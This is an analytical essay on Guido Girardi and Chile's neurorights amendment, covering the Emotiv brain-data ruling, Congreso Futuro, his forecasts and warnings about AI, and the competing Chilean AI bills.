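The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the claim on 24 May 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August, in a ruling written by Justice Ángela Vivanco. The court treated the 2021 amendment as a direct mandate to protect people, but took its main rule from Law 20.120 of 2006, which requires prior, express and informed consent for scientific research on human beings. It held that Emotiv needed specific consent that stated the purpose of the research. Under the ruling, the company could not avoid this requirement by making the data anonymous afterwards, or infer consent to research from the terms a customer accepts when buying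 a device.

This is the most persuasive part of the ruling. It resembles what Girardi told his committee in 2020, when he called people's consent to apps false because the terms are too long to read and the apps will not work unless people agree. It also answers Emotiv's best point, that he had agreed to everything, because he had agreed only as a customer.

The court then reasoned that a technology that records something as private as brain activity needs an official review before it goes on sale. It found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy by selling the Insight without all the relevant authorisations or an assessment by the health authority. This finding is harder to defend, because the health authority had just told the courts that no authorisation was needed. Belisario and colleagues object that the court gave the institute a new task without identifying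 a legal basis for it, and in effect applied a bill that Congress had not passed. Bravo Alliende (2024), in *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas*, discusses the case as a question of how far judges should defer to expert agencies. The missing customs certificate was a real irregularity, but it has little to do with mental privacy.

The court's orders were narrower than its reasoning. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset, and it ordered the Public Health Institute and customs to examine the device and decide what the law required. It did not order a new privacy policy or suspend sales, and the institute could still conclude, as it had before, that the Insight needed no authorisation.

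Chile's Supreme Court also left open whether brain recordings are personal data under Law 19.628 and, if so, whether they count as sensitive data, which gets extra protection. The court relied on Law 20.120, which requires a document signed by the participant, the head of the research and the director of the centre where it takes place. It is hard to see how a company that sells headsets over the internet would comply, and the court did not explain.

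### Whether Chile needed neurorights

Belisario and colleagues think Chile already had the protection it needed. The constitution covered integrity and privacy, and separate laws covered research (Law 20.120), personal data (Law 19.628) and consent in health care. They argue that a machine that reads thoughts would threaten the right to privacy without creating a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life.

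The Emotiv case mostly supports the amendment's critics. The consent rule dated from 2006, and the court could have ordered deletion under the data protection law alone. The amendment's effect on judges is uncertain. It may have made them take brain data seriously, since the ruling begins with it, but the Court of Appeals had the same amendment and still rejected the claim. Colombara's own research also supports the critics. He was working with lawyers from 14 countries, none of which had rules specifically on neural data. They found preliminarily that most of these countries favored treating such data as sensitive personal data, which would be a modest change to an ordinary law.

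Critics also find the concepts muddled. López Silva and Madrid (2022) examined the conceptual and legal basis of the reform, and López Silva had earlier objected that talk of neurorights attributes emotions, freedom and other features of the whole person to the brain. He also asked what the law should do if someone gives informed consent to a change in their brain and suffers serious psychological harm from it. Neither the amendment nor the Emotiv ruling resolves this question. The adopted text is much less vague than the original proposal, however, because its term "brain activity" refers to something an instrument can measure, unlike free will. Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the University of Chile, defended the general wording because it would still apply to technologies that nobody had thought of yet.

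Whether the law came too early depends on the danger in question. Girardi argued that Congress always legislates too late. By the time it had finished a law on digital television, he said, the law was obsolete, and he thought the same delay had let the platforms grow beyond control. His argument is reasonable for the collection of brain data, since Emotiv was selling its headset to the public within months of the amendment. It is much weaker for implanted thoughts and false memories, and Belisario and colleagues are right that legislators cannot write sensible rules for a situation they can only imagine. They prefer technical guidelines and supervised trials, which regulators can revise as the technology develops. Such guidelines would have suited the second bill better than its broad prohibition.

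Their harshest charge is that neurorights in Chile have served more as a political tool than as legal protection. They find the near-unanimous votes worrying and see little real debate behind them. The record shows a little more debate than they suggest. The committee heard neuroscientists, philosophers and lawyers over several sessions, and some of them criticised the texts in detail. Outside Congress, *¿Cómo avanzar en los nuevos neuroderechos y en su regulación?* (Barcia Lehmann, Bedecarratz Scholz and colleagues, 2021) collected comments by eleven authors on both bills while they were still before the Senate. But no senator voted against the amendment, and many of the speeches were about making history.

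Belisario and colleagues describe the lawsuit as staged to lend legitimacy to the stalled bill. They point out that Girardi, a doctor and former president of the Senate, knew exactly what he was buying and took the risk voluntarily. They do not claim to be even-handed, since they set aside writers who see benefits in the reforms, and they wrongly say that Emotiv's defence described the headset as a device for cars. But they are probably right that this was a test case, since Girardi bought the headset soon after the amendment took effect, recorded his brain activity and went to court without first asking the company to delete the data.

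That weakens his claim to be an injured consumer, but it does not make the complaint wrong. Emotiv was keeping brain recordings for research under terms that every buyer had to accept, and a buyer with no political career could have brought the same claim.

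## After the Senate and his warnings about AI, 2021–2026

Girardi left the Senate in March 2022 and has since promoted Congreso Futuro as executive vice president of Fundación Encuentros del Futuro. The Senate still helps organise the forum, and his old and new roles are easy to confuse. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Autoridades y expositores compartieron las primicias de Congreso Futuro 2024* (2024) gives his foundation title but also calls him a senator, almost two years after his term ended.

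### Recent editions and versions abroad

The forum returned to live audiences in January 2023 after two years online. According to the organisers' press release, which Mediabanco (2023) published, more than 40,000 people attended in Santiago and the regions, and over 4 million joined online. In the same release, Senator Chahuán, then chair of the Future Challenges Committee, reported more than a million "virtual interactions".

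The main subject of the 2023 edition was the metaverse, virtual worlds that people enter with headsets, though it opened with an AI model that answered questions as Charles Darwin. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six weeks earlier, which was too little time to organize a program of 120 speakers around it. Girardi calls Congreso Futuro a barometer of the future, but it was a little late in making AI its central theme, which it did the following year.

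The 2026 edition ran from 12 to 17 January, with 120 speakers, including three Nobel laureates. Marca Chile, the country's promotion agency, reports 65,000 visitors, but some may have registered without attending. The University of Chile's Center for Mathematical Modeling (CMM, 2026), which had a stand at the event, describes about the same number as "registered participants nationwide". The CMM puts online views at just over 110,000, far below the millions of earlier years, though the organisers may have counted differently.

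Chahuán told the centre that ideas from the forum later became laws, and gave the food labelling law as an example. That law can't have come from the forum, because the bill is more than four years older. The neurorights amendment is a much better example.

A youth edition for people aged 15 to 29 took place in August 2026. *Congreso Jóvenes Futuro apuesta por desconectar para volver a pensar* (Corvalán, 2026) describes it as an attempt to get young people away from automatic scrolling and back to talking in person.

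The plans to take the forum abroad have also had some results, by Girardi's account. He told Marca Chile that his team had visited Bolivia, held a "Congress of the Future" in Spain and taken the forum to Morocco, where it worked with parliament and universities. He said the partner in Spain was SEGIB, the secretariat that serves the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries, and that the king attended. He didn't make clear whether the Bolivian visit included a full event. He also said that the United Nations had turned his team's initiatives into global models, and then made the more modest and more plausible claim that UNESCO wants Congreso Futuro to become one.

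### Algorithms and platforms

In his 2021 interview with CILAC, Girardi worried most that people were letting algorithms make their decisions without any resistance. His examples included Waze, which tells drivers where to turn, and Tinder, which he said turns love into mathematics. He also thought the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, showed that machines now decide how people vote.

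These examples differ in how much choice people give up. Drivers who follow Waze let the app choose their route, while Tinder users still choose from the profiles an algorithm shows them. Cambridge Analytica is the weakest example. Girardi linked it to the Brexit vote, but Britain's data protection regulator found in 2020 that the firm had played no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

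He was more convincing about why platforms are powerful. He said data is the oil of this century and algorithms are its engines, except that oil runs out and data grows as companies use it. A service with many users collects more data, which helps it improve and attract more users, so a small lead can grow very large. He therefore called the platforms a "new empire".

Girardi also exaggerated the reach of technology companies. He said that private platforms, rather than NASA, now travelled to Mars. No company had reached the planet, and NASA had landed a rover there seven months earlier. His claim that Google and Facebook "win all the Nobel Prizes" was also wrong in 2021, although two Google DeepMind researchers shared the chemistry prize in 2024.

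### The numbers

Girardi told CILAC that AI improved a hundredfold from one year to the next. He predicted that within ten years quantum computing would double memory capacity every second and make AI a million times more powerful than the year before. He also predicted that by 2045 AI would be a billion times more powerful than all human beings combined.

The first and last of these figures contradict each other. Even if the AI of 2021 was only as powerful as one person, growth of a hundredfold a year would take it past the 2045 level by 2031.

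A hundredfold is also too high by existing measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Multiplying the two rates gives a factor of roughly 11 to 14 a year. Progress may well have sped up since then. But there is no unit for how "powerful" an AI is, so a claim of a hundredfold or a billionfold can't really be tested until someone specifies what to measure.

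The forecast about memory is impossible. If a computer started with one bit and doubled its memory every second, in under five minutes it would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Girardi may have misunderstood a real property of quantum computers. Each extra qubit, the quantum version of a bit, doubles the number of values needed to describe the machine's state, but measuring the machine gives only one ordinary bit per qubit.

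The 2045 figure appears to come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. El Maule Informa reported that Iván Suazo, a vice-rector of the Universidad Autónoma de Chile, attributed the same forecast to Kurzweil when he announced a series of panels with Girardi, probably in 2022. Girardi didn't name Kurzweil in the CILAC interview, but he went on to warn that Silicon Valley wants to be immortal and surpass humans, and Kurzweil is among the best-known people there who hope for that. Girardi accepted the forecast without asking whether it was right, but treated it as a threat.

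At one of those panels he predicted that half of all jobs would disappear within 20 to 30 years, according to El Maule Informa. He may have had in mind a well-known 2013 Oxford estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. That study estimated which jobs machines could technically do, not how many would disappear.

Girardi's worry was still reasonable. AI has advanced very quickly since 2021, and he spoke about this before most of his colleagues did. But the numbers made his warning sound more scientific than it was, and a legislator who believed them would have had no idea how much time there was to act.

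### The argument of the 2026 column

By 2026 Girardi worried less about what companies do with data and more about whether human beings will last. He sets out his argument in *Recuperar la tecnología que nos hizo humanos* (Girardi, 2026), a column of 30 June for ExponencIAl, a new project of the public broadcaster TVN.

Girardi begins the column by claiming that technology made us human. He writes that we would still be in the trees if an ancestor had not stood up seven million years ago. Without stone tools we would have remained herbivores, without fire the brain would not have grown, and without the printing press there would have been no Renaissance and no French or American Revolution. He says all these technologies extended human abilities without replacing people, because a tool such as a hammer always remained a tool.

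AI is different, he continues, because it can learn and evolve by itself and could displace people. Institutions built on a human scale can no longer understand or govern a world that moves this fast. He sees a risk that institutions will become obsolete, and a deeper risk that humans will be replaced. Our ancestors put an end to *Homo erectus*, he writes, as *Homo erectus* did to *Homo habilis*, and something may now do the same to us. He therefore argues that people have to decide now what they want to preserve of being human.

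The history is shaky. Standing up is not a technology, and Girardi himself says it was probably accidental. Chimpanzees eat meat without stone blades. Our ancestors' brains had been growing for over a million years before the date he gives for the control of fire, and the Renaissance had begun in Italy before Gutenberg printed anything. His broader point, that tools and human bodies shaped each other, doesn't depend on these details.

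Some earlier technologies did replace people. The printing press, for example, put copyists out of work. His own list also includes the domestication of plants and animals, which reproduce and change from one generation to the next, so not every technology before AI was like a hammer.

A better version of his argument is that earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, and people moved to tasks the machines could not do. If a machine can learn any task, people may have no other tasks to move to. This is a serious reason to treat AI differently from the plough, and it doesn't depend on a claim about what made us human.

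### Whether AI could replace humans as a species

Girardi's comparison with extinct humans is dramatic but gives his argument little support. The last known *Homo erectus* lived on Java a little over 100,000 years ago and seems to have died out before our species arrived there. *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* shared part of East Africa for close to half a million years, so it is far from clear that one drove the other extinct. Neanderthals would have been a better example, because they met modern humans and then disappeared.

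Even with a better example, evolution is an odd model for AI. Nobody decided that *Homo sapiens* should appear, whereas AI systems exist because companies pay to train them, customers buy them and governments allow it. This supports Girardi's conclusion that people face an ethical choice, but it undermines his description of the danger as an evolutionary process. It also raises the question of who is making that choice now. In 2021 he named Google and Facebook, but the column names no company.

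The word "replacement" covers at least three dangers here. People could lose their jobs to AI. They could also alter their bodies until they were no longer human in today's sense. Girardi had discussed this in 2021, and he returns to it when he writes that biotechnology can produce in seconds what would take natural evolution millions of years. Finally, AI systems could escape human control, as he implied in August 2026 when he told Marca Chile that firm decisions were needed before control of the future "slips from our hands".

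A government would respond to job losses with training and benefits, and to changes to the human body with medical rules. Neither would help much against a loss of control over AI, which would require limits on how companies build and test their most capable systems. Girardi's column doesn't separate these three problems, so it gives a legislator little idea where to begin.

### The pope and the Dark Enlightenment

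Girardi presents the choice as a conflict between two worldviews. One is Pope Leo XIV's call to recover humanism, which Girardi identifies with human rights, equality and democracy. Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, had recently appeared. *Que Universidad para que humanidad* (2026), a Chilean Catholic university paper, gives its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo's call appeals to people across party lines in Chile. *La luz de Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an Ideas & Propuestas paper from a foundation named after the founder of the right-wing UDI, also recommends the encyclical.

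He puts the Dark Enlightenment on the other side, describing it as an ideology at the heart of Silicon Valley that fights the values of the Enlightenment to reach a "posthumanity". The British philosopher Nick Land named the movement in a 2012 essay, and the American programmer Curtis Yarvin is its other main writer. Both reject democracy and equality, so the part of Girardi's description about Enlightenment values is fair.

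The claim about Silicon Valley needs qualification. Marc Andreessen, one of its most prominent investors, included Land among the "patron saints" of his 2023 manifesto for technology, so these ideas have wealthy admirers. But that list contains dozens of names, and one investor's reading is weak evidence about a whole industry. The link with posthumanity is also weak. Land welcomes the idea of machines overtaking us, while Yarvin mostly wants a state run like a company. Many transhumanists, who want to improve the human body with technology, do not oppose democracy.

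That distinction is clearer at Girardi's own forum than in his column. The programme for its 2026 edition, Congreso Futuro (2026), lists Zoltan Istvan, an American who writes about transhumanism and AI as tools for human evolution, on the first day. Two days later, three philosophers, including the Spanish digital humanist José María Lassalle, shared a session on AI's influence. Girardi deserves credit for giving the stage to Istvan, with whom he presumably disagrees.

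### What he wants done

Girardi writes of extinction in the column, but he does not ask anyone to stop building AI. He wants to put it at the service of humanity. He took the same position at the university panel, where he said that he was not against technologies and wanted to regulate how people use them. His remedy in the column is for universities, intellectuals and public institutions to work together again. He proposed essentially the same remedy for government in 2011, for a much smaller problem.

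At the panel he went further and suggested that universities should have a monopoly on designing the future. A year earlier he had complained to CILAC that the best advances now came from private companies rather than universities. If that is true, universities would need the computers and staff to catch up, and he has not explained how they would get them.

The closest thing to a response to Girardi's warnings about AI is LatamGPT, a language model for Latin America that Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence develops with institutions across the region. Girardi told Marca Chile that its success came from cooperation between scientific and academic bodies. The project fits his views well, because a model that public institutions control is a plausible way to make AI serve local needs and makes the region a little less dependent on the companies he calls an empire.

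His support for data centres fits less easily with his warnings about AI. In the same interview he said that Chile has ideal conditions for large ones, and that the country should direct AI towards mining, energy, food from the sea and astronomy. Their biggest customers are the American platforms. Chile could benefit from the investment and perhaps gain some influence over the companies using the centres, but Girardi asked for no conditions in return. He also did not mention the centres' use of water or electricity, which is surprising from a politician who describes himself as an environmentalist.

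The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since he has never called for a halt. But their timing is hard to reconcile, because he says ethical decisions have to come before control is lost and, in the same answer, encourages the infrastructure that more powerful AI would need. Marca Chile exists to improve the country's image and had asked him how to build on Chile's leadership, so the setting probably encouraged optimism. His position would still have been more coherent if he had attached a condition or two, such as reserving some computing capacity for Chilean universities.

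He has also said little about how to make AI safe. He has no known public position on technical alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, though it bears directly on his fear of losing control. On 2 December 2026 he discussed AI's rapid advance and how it could transform society with the journalist Juan Manuel Astorga on Radio Infinita's *Mirada Infinita* (2026).

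### Chile's AI bill

Girardi does not appear to have taken a public position on Chile's AI bill either, even though the committee he helped found is now in charge of it. Gabriel Boric's government introduced the bill in May 2024 and drew on the committee's earlier work, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) explains that the bill follows the European Union's law. It bans some uses, including harmful manipulation, and places stricter duties on AI in areas such as health and employment.

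The committee approved the bill in general on 26 October 2026, according to Gandolfi's *Ley de IA en Chile* (2026), which warns that the details remain open. José Antonio Kast's government wants a very different law. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, had already promised a more flexible text without risk categories, as Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported. Her replacement text reached Congress on 4 December. It would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leave penalties to other laws, according to Olmos and Rivera's *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (2026).

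Much of the delay comes from a change of government and a disagreement about how much to regulate, which legislators on both sides understand well. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Girardi's complaint that institutions are too slow for AI. His wish to regulate uses is closer to Boric's version, and the ban on harmful manipulation addresses the fear he expressed in 2021. If he wants political decisions about AI now, Chile's Congress is about to make one.
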